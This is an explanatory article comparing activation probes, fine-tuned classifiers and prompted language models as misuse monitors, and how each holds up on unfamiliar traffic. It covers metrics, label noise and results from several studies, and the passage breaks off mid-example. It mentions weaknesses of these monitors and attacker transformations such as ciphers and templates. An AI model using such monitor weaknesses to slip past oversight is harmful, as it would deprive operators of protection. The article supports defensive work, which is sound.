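# How activation probes, fine-tuned classifiers and prompted language models hold up when misuse detection meets unfamiliar traffic

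## What are the three kinds of classifier, and what changes when they meet real traffic?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some users get around this training, so many companies also run a monitor, which is a classifier that scores how harmful each incoming message looks. If the score is high enough, the company can block the message, check it more closely or keep a record of it.

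Developers build these monitors in three main ways. An activation probe is a very small classifier whose input is the numbers that the served model (the one the user is talking to) computes internally while processing a message. A fine-tuned classifier is a separate language model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. A prompted classifier is a general language model that is given written instructions for judging a text but has not been trained for the task. Developers build and tune all three on collected examples, and users then send messages that look different from those examples.

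Suppose a student asks a chatbot how the attackers got into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. Researchers call this a hard negative, a harmless question that resembles a harmful one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives a question about the same breach as an example of a message that a cyberattack monitor at Google must let through. Here is what each kind of classifier does with the student's question.

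### The probe

The served model splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and computes 8,192 numbers per token at each. A model already computes these activations to write its answer, so a probe that reuses them adds almost no computation.

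For one token, a linear probe computes

score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the token's activation at a chosen layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·x is the sum of the activation's numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises the further x lies along it.

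To find w and b, a developer runs texts with known labels through the served model, stores the activations, and adjusts the probe until harmful texts score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. The served model does not change. On one layer of Llama-3.3-70B the adjustment involves 8,193 numbers, which is tiny by the standards of the field. The choice of layer is a matter of trial. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, settled on layer 31 of 80 after comparing layers on their training data, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, join the activations of all layers into one long list. (McKenzie and colleagues look for "high-stakes" conversations, those that could lead to significant harm. That takes in a worried patient as well as a criminal, so theirs is a neighbouring task to misuse detection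 and not quite the same one.)

The formula gives a number for each token, but the developer wants one number for the whole message. Combining the token numbers into one is called pooling, and the choice of method matters a good deal. For example, a 1,000-token message might contain one harmful sentence of 20 tokens, with w·x + b equal to 3 at each token in that sentence and −2 at every other token.

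- The mean of all the values is −1.9, and the sigmoid turns that into a score of 0.13. The sentence drowns.
- The maximum is 3, for a score of 0.95. But a harmless message in which a single stray token reaches 3 also scores 0.95.
- The maximum of rolling means averages over a short window, say 10 tokens, and takes the highest average. The harmful sentence still gives 3, while the stray token gives −1.5 and a score of 0.18.

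An attention-weighted probe learns how much each token should count, using two lists of weights, q and v. Token t gets a weight proportional to e^(q·x_t), scaled so that all the token weights add up to 1, and the message's value is the weighted sum of the v·x_t. If the learned q gives each token in the harmful sentence 100 times the weight of any token outside it, the sentence carries about two thirds of the total weight, and the message's value is roughly 1.4, which corresponds to a score of 0.8.

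These probes have many variants. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, train on the mean, but in use their probe keeps a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and takes the highest value that average reaches. Kramár and colleagues put a small neural network between the activations and the pooling. Some probes skip pooling and use the activation at a single position. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, uses the last token of the user's message, because the model has processed the whole message by then. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, append a short instruction and use the activation at its end.

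### The fine-tuned classifier

A fine-tuned classifier receives the student's question as text and computes its own activations instead of using the served model's. A language model's last layer normally converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so that the model can choose the next one. To turn the model into a classifier, McKenzie and colleagues replace that layer with a classification head, which computes a single score from the final activation.

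A fine-tuned classifier's linear head does much the same arithmetic as a linear probe. Training a probe changes only w and b, while fine-tuning also changes the weights that produce x, which can number in the billions. The classifier can therefore build features that the original model lacked, but it can also much more easily fit accidental patterns in its training examples.

Some developers keep the vocabulary layer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues add a fixed question after the message, train the model to continue with "harmful" or "not", and use the probability of "harmful" as the score. Published fine-tuned classifiers are called guard models, and most comparisons include Meta's LlamaGuard.

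A variant between the probe and the separate classifier retrains only the last layers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues run the message through the served model, take the activations from near the end, and pass them through a copy of the final layers trained to classify. They tried copies of one, two, four or more layers, up to half the model. The original layers still write the answers, so the classifier cannot make them worse.

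### The prompted classifier

For a prompted classifier, the developer writes instructions, something like "decide whether the following message asks for help with a cyberattack", and gives them to a general language model along with the student's question. The developer can then get a verdict from the model in two ways.

The simpler way to get a decision from a prompted language model is to have it write one. Kramár and colleagues do this with several of Google's Gemini models and use a program to extract the decision from the reply. This gives only a yes or no, so a developer who finds that the classifier flags too many students has no threshold to adjust and must reword the instructions or change the model.

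The other way is to compare the likelihoods of two answers. McKenzie and colleagues supply two continuations, one classifying the conversation as high-stakes and the other as low-stakes, and measure how likely the model is to produce each. If the log-likelihoods are −1.2 and −2.6, the score is e^(−1.2) / (e^(−1.2) + e^(−2.6)), or about 0.80. This gives a graded score like a probe's. It also avoids the problem that a model will sometimes refuse to discuss an unpleasant message, even to classify it.

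Prompted classifiers need no training, but their instructions can still be tuned. McKenzie and colleagues wrote four versions of the instructions and kept, for each model, the one that did best on development data. Most of that data came from the same sources as the later tests, so the instructions may already fit the tests a little. Anyone comparing prompted classifiers with trained ones has to take this into account.

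### What each one needs

A probe needs access to the served model's internals. Fomin assumes a defender who can record activations while the model runs but cannot alter the model. A company that rents a model through an interface that returns only text cannot run a probe. Separate fine-tuned classifiers and prompted classifiers need only the text, so one of them can guard any number of different models. The fine-tuned variant that retrains the last layers needs the served model's internals, as a probe does. But a probe works on the message as the served model has processed it, along with everything else in that model's context. Fomin points out that the text-only interface of guard models has no place for descriptions of the tools an AI agent can call, and some malicious instructions only make sense alongside those descriptions.

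The three also get their definition of harm from different sources. A probe learns from labelled examples, but it can use only distinctions already present in the served model's activations. A fine-tuned classifier also learns from labelled examples, and it builds on what its base model learned from general text. A prompted classifier relies on its model's general training and a written description of harm, which the developer can revise in an afternoon.

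Any of the three kinds of classifier can judge the model's reply as well as the user's message. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues score the two together while the model is still writing the reply. Most published comparisons cover only incoming messages.

### What changes in real traffic

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a classifier and the data it then has to classify. It matters because training gives weight to any feature that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, whether or not that feature has to do with harm. If the harmless examples are company emails and the harmful ones are attack prompts with a recognisable layout, a classifier can learn to treat the look of an email as evidence that a text is harmless. This problem arises easily. In Fomin's benchmark, six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious text and five contain only benign text,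 so any clue that a text came from one of those eleven also reveals its label.

A new author or source is thus the most basic kind of shift. McKenzie and colleagues trained on texts that they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write for the purpose, and tested on six collections from elsewhere. These differ from the training texts in several ways at once:

| Texts | Origin | Subject | Turns | Mean length in tokens |
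|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, like the training data | GPT-4o | many | one | 99 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | real | many | several | 276 |
| MT Samples | real | medical reports | one | 785 |
| MTS Dialog | real | doctor and patient | several | 328 |
| ToolACE | synthetic | use of software tools | several | 804 |
| Mental Health | real | social media posts | one | 170 |
| Aya Redteaming | real | many | one | 23 |

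McKenzie and colleagues also measured the shift in vocabulary using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two collections use words with the same frequencies. The divergence was 0.02 for fresh synthetic texts and between 0.82 and 2.50 for the six outside collections.

Traffic also changes from one product to another. Kramár and colleagues trained on ordinary messages from one Google service that runs Gemini and tested on coding requests from another. People who ask for help with a program write differently from people who want to chat, and their requests look more like requests for help with a cyberattack.

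Message length can change by orders of magnitude. The short attack messages in the Gemini data have fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless ones average more than 900,000, close to the most the model accepts. This could matter because of how pooling divides weight among tokens. In the 1,000-token message above, attention gave the harmful sentence two thirds of the weight. If the same sentence appeared in a 900,000-token message and kept its 100-to-1 advantage over each surrounding token, its share would fall to about 0.2%.

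Longer conversations pose a different problem because the harm may not be in any single message. Kramár and colleagues built conversations that start innocently and turn malicious over several exchanges, along with matching ones that stay innocent. A classifier trained on single messages has no examples of this pattern in its training data.

Developers who work in English can easily overlook other languages. Of the roughly 8,000 synthetic texts that McKenzie and colleagues made, 4,862 are in English, and about a thousand each are in Hindi, German and French. A message in Korean would be out of distribution for any classifier trained on them.

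The mix of messages also changes. McKenzie and colleagues used test sets that were half high-stakes and half low-stakes, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts with an even split. In real traffic, harmful messages are so rare that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues leave them out of their cost estimates. The harmless messages differ too. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) contrast Dolly, a curated set of instructions, with ToxicChat and WildChat, which hold prompts from actual chatbot users.

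Probes face one more shift, which can happen even when the users stay the same. When a developer replaces the served model with a new version, the activations change but w and b do not. Shire and Kim (2026) study this case in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. A text classifier separate from the served model still receives the same input.

None of these shifts involves someone trying to evade the classifier. A person who keeps rewriting a message until it passes is a separate problem, and a test on a fixed dataset does not measure how well the classifier handles it.

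### How to score a classifier

The monitor flags every message that scores above a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful messages it flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share it misses. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless messages it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both TPR and FPR. A developer usually picks an acceptable FPR, scores a set of harmless messages, and sets the threshold so that this share of them scores above it. With 1,000 harmless messages and a target FPR of 1%, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores.

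AUROC measures a classifier without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked harmful message scores above a randomly picked harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", the curve of TPR against FPR across all thresholds. Most of that area comes from thresholds nobody would use. A monitor that flags 30% of harmless messages is useless for blocking, yet FPRs of 30% and above make up 70% of the plot's width.

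Two imaginary classifiers each score the same 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages. Classifier A scores 95 of the harmful messages above every harmless one and the other five below every harmless one. Classifier B does badly on hard negatives. It scores 50 harmless messages, including the Equifax question, above all 100 harmful ones, and the other 950 harmless messages below them.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
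|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 95% | 0% |
| AUROC on a logarithmic FPR scale, 0.1% to 10% | 0.95 | 0.15 |

A and B both order 95% of the pairs correctly, so their AUROCs are identical. But a developer who can tolerate ten false alarms per 1,000 harmless messages catches 95 harmful messages with A and none with B, because B ranks 50 harmless messages above every harmful one.

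TPR at 1% FPR, in the middle row, is the usual strict measure. McKenzie and colleagues justify it as the share of positive cases a monitor can catch at a false positive rate that users might accept. But it depends on a handful of harmless messages near the threshold, so a few odd ones can change it a lot. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore compute an AUROC with FPR on a logarithmic scale, from 0.1% to 10%. This gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%, and leaves out everything above 10%. In the table, the area is scaled so that a perfect classifier scores 1.

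A prompted classifier that answers only yes or no has a single false positive rate and a single true positive rate rather than a curve, so it has no AUROC. To compare such classifiers with their probes, Kramár and colleagues use a weighted average of error rates. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary harmless messages, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. These weights reflect a judgement about what hurts a product most, so a developer with other priorities could rank the same classifiers differently.

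Distribution shift can damage these measures separately. It may change the order of the scores so that harmful messages no longer rank highest, which lowers AUROC. Or it may raise every score by the same amount. Shire and Kim point out that this leaves AUROC unchanged but moves some harmless messages from just under the threshold to above it. A developer can still notice the change by counting false alarms at the old threshold, or by checking whether the scores of a stored set of harmless messages have moved.

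## How do the three compare on data that none of them was trained on?

McKenzie and colleagues tested all three kinds of classifier on the same six outside datasets. Their probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916. It beat every classifier built on a model with one billion weights and some built on models with eight to twelve billion, but scored below the best fine-tuned classifier and the two largest prompted models. On new synthetic texts from the same source as its training data, the probe scored above 0.99, about 0.08 higher than on the outside datasets.

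It isn't easy to tell how much of this ranking comes from the three methods and how much from the study's models, data and labels.

### Training texts from GPT-4o

The team wanted texts whose stakes came from the situation rather than from a few alarming words. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too heavily on particular vocabulary. They instead had GPT-4o first write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given subject, group of people and type of consequence. For the environment, teachers and students, and permanent harm, the high-stakes situation was a school class that discovers a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea, and the low-stakes one was a school composting project that pupils had lost interest in. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping tone, language, length and format the same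 across the pair. In this example, both messages are anxious questions, one about gathering evidence against the plant and the other about renewing pupils' interest in composting.

GPT-4o then rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating, and the team dropped messages with ratings of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order, and removed the texts whose words most clearly gave away the label. That classifier labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly, using words such as "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "whiskers" for low stakes, so vocabulary was a strong clue to the label.

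The finished probe relies partly on that clue. It flagged a harmless message about picking up a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the team deleted the word "emergency". But vocabulary can't account for most of what the probe does, because a classifier the team trained on word statistics from the same texts did far worse on the outside collections.

The team also trained probes on only one language, tone, length or format and tested them on the others. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, so the drop from 0.99 to 0.916 probably comes from things that GPT-4o's texts lacked altogether, such as long exchanges, medical paperwork and software tools.

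### The six test sets

For each outside collection, the team drew between 1,000 and 4,000 texts and had GPT-4o rate them with the same instructions. They labeled texts rated 1 to 3 low-stakes and texts rated 8 to 10 high-stakes. They discarded the texts in between and those on which GPT-4o reported low confidence, then balanced what remained.

The team used development examples from four of the six collections while building the classifiers. No classifier in the main comparison was trained on these examples, but they influenced the instructions given to the prompted models, the kind of probe the team favoured and the settings for fine-tuning. Only Mental Health and Aya Redteaming were used in neither training nor development.

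| Test set | Development examples | Test examples | Low-stakes texts allowed above the threshold at 1% FPR | How the probes did against the language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 1,028 | 2,984 | 14 | Roughly level, AUROC 0.95 |
| ToolACE | 328 | 734 | 3 | Roughly level, with many misses |
| MT Samples | 278 | 604 | 3 | Roughly level |
| MTS Dialog | 274 | 86 | 0 | Roughly level |
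| Mental Health | none | 540 | 2 | Behind nearly all |
| Aya Redteaming | none | 1,513 | 7 | Ahead of all but prompted Llama-3.3-70B, AUROC 0.90 |

### How the team built each classifier

The main probes use layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. The team tried six ways of pooling and trained each probe three times from different random starting points. Attention-weighted, softmax and mean pooling did best. Softmax pooling gives each token a weight that grows with the token's own score, so it needs one list of learned weights where attention needs two. The team suggests that these three did best because they take every token into account, and whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole of it. The probe that used only the last token did poorly throughout. Attention had the best mean AUROC on the development examples, above 0.95, so the team used it for the remaining experiments, although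 softmax pooling did slightly better on the test sets.

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Google's open models Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B as classifiers. They trained each model on the same synthetic texts as the probes and used a held-out part of those texts to decide when to stop training. They did not fine-tune the two biggest models in the study, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, because of technical limitations.

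The prompted classifiers were the same four models plus those two. The choice among the four sets of instructions mattered a great deal, especially for the smaller models. The team chose the instructions using an earlier version of the datasets, so some models did not get the ones that suited them best.

### The ranking

The prompted Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B and the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had the highest mean AUROC. The attention and softmax probes came next, ahead of the prompted Llama-3.1-8B, both versions of Gemma-3-12B and all the one-billion-parameter models.

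Fine-tuned and prompted classifiers can each score above or below the probe, depending on the model they start from, so neither method is inherently better than probing. Scores also vary much less among the leading classifiers than between test sets.

On the Mental Health posts, every language model beat the probes, except that the softmax probe beat the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. McKenzie and colleagues write that they do not know why, but they found many false alarms on very short posts that lack context, such as "What's the schedule?", and others on longer posts about depression in which the writer was mostly describing how they cope. Messages in the synthetic training data usually include their context, so the very short posts are unlike what the probes learned from.

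The result was reversed on Aya Redteaming, a multilingual collection of prompts that people wrote to draw harmful answers out of a model. Here the probes clearly beat every classifier except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The team's explanation is that the line between high and low stakes is especially blurry in this collection, and that different language models may draw it in different places. Both of the classifiers that did well depend on Llama-3.3-70B, since the probes use its activations and the prompted classifier uses its answers. If the explanation is right, the probes' best result is due more to Llama-3.3-70B than to probing.

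Any classifier working from the text of a conversation is limited when the stakes depend on where the AI agent is deployed, as they can in ToolACE. A stock price matters little in most chats but a lot when the agent serves a financial company's customers. The probe missed many such cases.

### What 43% against 55% means in use

At a 1% FPR, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes texts and the best language model, which McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues identify as the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, caught 55%. The prompted Llama-3.1-8B also caught more than the probes at this rate, although it trailed them on AUROC. Similarly, within Anthropic HH-RLHF, the probes beat the fine-tuned classifiers when measured over the whole ROC curve but did about as badly at low false positive rates. The strongest prompted model did well on both measures.

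Both figures come from test sets in which half the messages are high-stakes. If only one message in a thousand were high-stakes and a company screened 100,000 messages, the probe would flag 43 of the 100 high-stakes messages and 999 of the others, so about one flag in 24 would be correct. The prompted Llama-3.3-70B would flag 55 high-stakes messages and 999 others, so about one flag in 19 would be correct. Neither is good enough to block users on its own, and McKenzie and colleagues say the same of their probes and most of the language models.

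They see more promise in settings where a flag only triggers a further check, because a developer can then accept a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, and at those rates the probe catches a much larger share of the positives. They therefore propose letting the probe screen everything and pass uncertain cases to a language model.

### Adding a few labelled examples from the target traffic

McKenzie and colleagues also used the development examples to measure how much a small amount of labelled real traffic improves a probe. For each of the four collections that had such examples, they took a probe already trained on the synthetic texts and trained it for another 20 passes on a balanced sample of development examples. They repeated this five times per sample size. They report that the mean AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94 with 32 examples and to above 0.97 with 256. The result with 256 examples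 is better than that of any of the language models, including the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

A probe trained only on development examples did worse than one trained first on the synthetic texts and then on development examples, even with 256 development examples.

The experiment supports the conclusions that a probe adapts quickly and that the gap between synthetic and real text accounts for much of its drop in performance. It doesn't show that a probe with 256 examples beats a fine-tuned classifier on new traffic, because the fine-tuned classifiers received no development examples, a limitation McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. The prompted models received none either, although a developer could easily paste a few labelled cases into the instructions.

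There is weak evidence that the probe would keep an advantage with very little data. When the team varied the number of synthetic texts, the probes needed fewer than Llama-3.1-8B and about as many as Llama-3.2-1B. But the team trained each classifier from scratch in that experiment, which is a different task from adapting one already trained on 8,000 texts.

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) reused the four collections that have development examples, kept the original labels, and trained probes on Gemma-3-27B activations. A probe trained only on real examples, drawn from all four development sets together, reached a mean AUROC of 0.840 with 30 examples, 0.903 with 80 and 0.961 with 590. When Checkervarty trained the same kind of probe on the test distributions themselves, holding out a fifth of the data at a time, the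 mean was 0.981.

In Checkervarty's experiments, probes trained on synthetic texts scored only 0.820 on ToolACE, compared with 0.964 or higher on the other three collections, even though the generating models had received a description of all four. Probes trained on matching data average 0.981 over the four sets, so the ToolACE probe must score at least 0.92 even if the other three are perfect. The activations therefore contain most of the information needed to reproduce the ToolACE labels, but the probes did not learn to use it from the synthetic texts.

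Checkervarty also tested whether the labelled examples have to come from the same collection as the test texts, and for high-stakes detection they mostly don't. A probe trained on real examples from the other three collections typically kept 95% of the improvement it got from all four. This is encouraging for a company that has labelled conversations from one product but none from the next. However, GPT-4o supplied the labels in all four collections, which makes transfer between them easier than it might be between products with different reviewers.

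### Does the probe win through its method or through the bigger model?

The main probe uses activations from Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, while the largest fine-tuned classifier has 12 billion. A developer who already serves Llama-3.3-70B can regard this as fair, since getting the activations takes almost no extra compute and a fine-tuned model of the same size would take far more to run. As a comparison of methods, though, it favors the probe because the probe draws on a much larger model.

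To see how much model size matters, McKenzie and colleagues also trained attention probes on two smaller models. They report the averages for prompted models twice, with different numbers, and both sets appear here.

| Model | Probe on the model's activations | Same model prompted, as given with the smaller probes | Same model prompted, as given with the tests of written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
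| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.877 | 0.916 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.913 | not given | 0.945 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.970 |

Probing a model with 8 billion weights instead of 70 billion lowers the score by only about 0.03. Both smaller probes still beat every one-billion-weight model, so the main conclusion about classifiers that need little compute doesn't depend on probing a very large model.

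The comparison with fine-tuning does change when the model is held constant. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that the team both probed and fine-tuned. Its probe scored 0.887, while its fine-tuned version scored above the 70B probe's 0.916, so fine-tuning won by at least 0.03. This result covers only one model, and the team trained no probe on Gemma-3-12B, whose fine-tuned version did worse.

Whether the probe beats prompting on Llama-3.1-8B depends on which of the two sets of averages is right. In one set, which matches the ranking in the main text, the probe is slightly ahead. In the other, the prompted model leads at every size by 0.03 to 0.05. On Llama-3.3-70B the prompted model leads in both sets, so the claim that large prompted models beat the probe holds whichever is right.

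A later study seems at first to show a much larger effect of model size. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on part of the same synthetic data, using Llama-3.1-8B. Their best probe scored 0.774 on Anthropic HH-RLHF. Their attention probe scored 0.755, down from 0.996 on held-out synthetic texts. They consider the smaller model the most plausible reason that their probes scored lower than the original probe.

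The smaller model probably doesn't explain the whole drop. When the original team moved from the 70B model to the 8B model, their mean over six test sets fell by 0.029, a total loss of about 0.17. A fall from 0.95 to 0.755 on Anthropic HH-RLHF would by itself be a loss of 0.195, so the other five test sets would have had to improve in total, which is possible but unlikely. Bajwa and Poesio also used 1,500 training examples per class, excluded the tokens that mark the structure of a chat, ran the model at reduced numerical precision and picked the layer by a different rule, and any of these could matter. Whatever the cause, two reasonable ways of building a probe from the same data and the same small model seem to have produced scores much further apart than those of the probe and the language models in the main ranking.

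### Random seeds and tuning

Fine-tuning the same model on the same texts from a different random starting point gave noticeably different results on the outside collections. McKenzie and colleagues single out Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B for this variation. They trained each fine-tuned classifier three times, which is enough to show the variation but too few to estimate the average precisely. The prompted models in this study don't vary in this way because the method is deterministic.

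Training settings mattered as much as luck. Changing how many training examples Gemma-3-12B processed between weight updates raised its AUROC on the development part of ToolACE from below 0.7 to around 0.9. The team found the better setting only because they had development examples from ToolACE to check against.

This makes the result for fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B hard to interpret. It did about as well as the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the four collections with development examples, and worse on Mental Health and Aya Redteaming, which had none to guide the settings. The team suspects insufficient tuning. The cause could also be a real weakness of large fine-tuned classifiers, which have many more ways to fit accidental features of the training texts, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A company that fine-tunes a classifier on synthetic texts and has no labelled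 traffic would also have to choose its settings without development examples.

The prompted models' scores also depended on their instructions. When asked to reason in writing before answering, Gemma-3-12B improved from 0.908 to 0.959, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.970 to 0.928. The one-billion-parameter Llama model failed to give a usable answer 77% of the time. A 0.05 gain from changing the instructions is enough to raise a prompted model's score above the probe's.

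### One labeller, and no ambiguous cases

GPT-4o wrote and rated the training texts and also rated the test texts, so every score in the study measures agreement with GPT-4o's ratings of what counts as high-stakes. The probes and fine-tuned classifiers were trained on GPT-4o's ratings, which may give them an advantage over the prompted models. Results from two stronger models hint at this. With written reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.960 and DeepSeek V3 scored 0.958, both below the best prompted Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues think the two models may interpret a subjective concept differently, and acknowledge that they spent less effort on the instructions for written reasoning.

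To check GPT-4o's labels, two people rated the same texts, about 20 from each collection. Their ratings matched GPT-4o's label 86.7% of the time and each other's 77.6% of the time. So GPT-4o is a reasonable stand-in for a human rater, although the samples are small and the margins of error overlap. On Aya Redteaming the two people agreed on only 58% of texts, not far above chance, so the AUROC of 0.90 there means less than it would on a collection with clear answers.

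Wrong labels most distort the TPR at a 1% FPR, which is the measure that matters most for deployment. ToolACE has 367 low-stakes test texts, so a 1% FPR lets three of them score above the threshold. If GPT-4o had wrongly labelled seven of the 367 as low-stakes, a flawless classifier would score those seven like the truly high-stakes texts, spread across the same range. To keep all but three of them below the threshold, the developer would have to set it about halfway down the high-stakes texts, which would give the classifier a TPR of about 50%. Seven errors in 367 is 2%, and people disagreed with GPT-4o on about 13% of the ToolACE texts they checked. Some of the gap between 43% and 100% may therefore come from wrong labels.

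Discarding the ambiguous texts has the opposite effect and makes every classifier look better. McKenzie and colleagues removed all texts rated 4 to 7 from the test sets, along with those on which GPT-4o's confidence was low (they give the cut-off as 8 in one place and 6 in another). Real traffic contains many such messages. The student's question about the Equifax breach could easily have been rated 4 to 7, as could many of the other hard negatives that push up the false positive rate. These test sets can't show whether the probes' or the language models' performance would drop more if the discarded texts were put back.

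## Does a probe hold up as well as a fine-tuned classifier given the same training data?

McKenzie and colleagues' main probe read activations from a much larger model than any of their fine-tuned classifiers, so their ranking can't separate the effects of method and model size. Anthropic has published two comparisons that come closer to doing so. In each, its researchers trained a probe and fine-tuned classifiers of several sizes on largely the same data, then tested them on attacks from outside that data. The probe did about as well as a small fine-tuned classifier. Only the earlier comparison included large fine-tuned classifiers, and those did better than the probe.

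### Probes against classifiers of five sizes

In the 2025 comparison, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained every classifier on the same roughly 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. Claude models wrote the prompts from a list of permitted and restricted content. The team then altered prompts, for instance by translating them, putting them into cipher or fitting them into templates that attackers use.

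The tests contain about 6,500 harmful prompts. The team made roughly 4,000 of them by altering a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, in some ways that appear in the training data and some that don't. The other 2,500 come from red-teamers, people a company invites to try to break through its safeguards. The harmless prompts include OR-Bench, a collection with many prompts that only look harmful, so false positive rates are higher than they would be on ordinary conversations.

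The served model is the largest of a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models. The team fine-tuned that model and four smaller ones from the same family as classifiers. Ranked from best to worst by AUROC on the logarithmic FPR scale, the order was roughly this:

| Classifier | Running cost as a share of the served model's |
|---|---|
| Largest model, every layer fine-tuned | 100% |
| Largest model, only the last layer retrained | 4.25% |
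| Second-largest model, fine-tuned (about level with the row above) | 25% |
| Middle model, fine-tuned | 9% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% |
| Suffix probe (about level with the row above) | 3% |
| Second-smallest model, fine-tuned | 2% |
| Smallest model, fine-tuned | 0.6% |
| Mean probe | 0.1% |

The 0.1% and 4.25% figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret. The suffix probe takes more compute than the others because the served model has to process an extra question about biological harm at the end of the message. The probe uses the activation at the end of that question.

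The mean probe and the moving-average probe are trained in the same way and differ only in how they pool the tokens of a new prompt. The moving-average probe does better than a fine-tuned classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the served model, while the mean probe does worse than every fine-tuned classifier, even one that uses 0.6%. A developer who tested only the mean probe would have concluded that probes in general do worse than fine-tuned classifiers.

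The best measure of what fine-tuning adds is the gap between the probes and the largest model with every layer fine-tuned, since both start from the same model and learn from the same prompts. The fine-tuned model performs much better, and two smaller fine-tuned models rank between it and the probes. Fine-tuning also beat probing on Llama-3.1-8B, the only model that McKenzie and colleagues both probed and fine-tuned. But running a fully fine-tuned copy of the served model on every message would double the computation, so few companies would do it.

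Among detectors that take little compute, the comparison may overstate the advantage of probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a company could train its small fine-tuned classifiers on much more data, or train them to imitate a larger model, and that this might shift the comparison back in their favour.

### Why one retrained layer did so well

The most surprising result is in the table's second row, where a classifier with one retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the served model. The team repeated the test with up to 16 retrained layers, using three orderings of the training data each time. There was no clear trend, and any gain from extra layers was within the variation between runs. All these versions performed slightly worse than the fully fine-tuned classifier.

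Training loss didn't predict this result. A classifier's loss is low when it gives a high probability to the correct label. The team measured each classifier's loss over the last 100 batches of training, about 3,200 synthetic prompts that the classifier hadn't yet learned from. On these prompts, the partly retrained models had far higher losses than fully fine-tuned models with the same test score. Their losses were similar to those of much smaller models, which did far worse on the shifted test.

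Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the explanation is the size of the underlying model. A partly retrained classifier still passes the message through nearly all of the largest Claude model, which probably holds much more general knowledge than a small model. That knowledge may add little on synthetic prompts, where a small model can get many labels right by learning how Claude tends to write harmful and harmless examples. It would help more on prompts written by red-teamers, because Claude's writing habits no longer indicate the label.

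Another explanation may be that loss depends on a classifier's confidence, which AUROC ignores. Suppose two classifiers rank the same prompts in the same order, but one gives each correct label a probability of 99% and the other 70%. Their losses are −ln 0.99 = 0.01 and −ln 0.70 = 0.36, yet their AUROCs are equal. A model with one retrained layer might rank prompts well but be less confident. The team didn't test the two explanations separately. Either way, a developer who compared low-compute classifiers by their loss on synthetic prompts would have badly undervalued the best one.

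### The 2022 argument that fine-tuning distorts features

The idea that changing fewer weights can help under distribution shift is older than these classifiers and comes from research on images. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which in their paper means training a new last layer, or head, on fixed features. They argued that fine-tuning can damage good features, and proved it for a simple two-layer model.

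A small example of the same form shows how the damage happens. Each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained model computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and a head multiplies it by v. The pretrained feature is perfect, because v = 2 gives the correct output for every input. But x₂ is 0 in every training example.

1. Linear probing leaves b₁ and b₂ alone and adjusts v. The training examples lead it to v = 2, which is also right for inputs where x₂ isn't 0.
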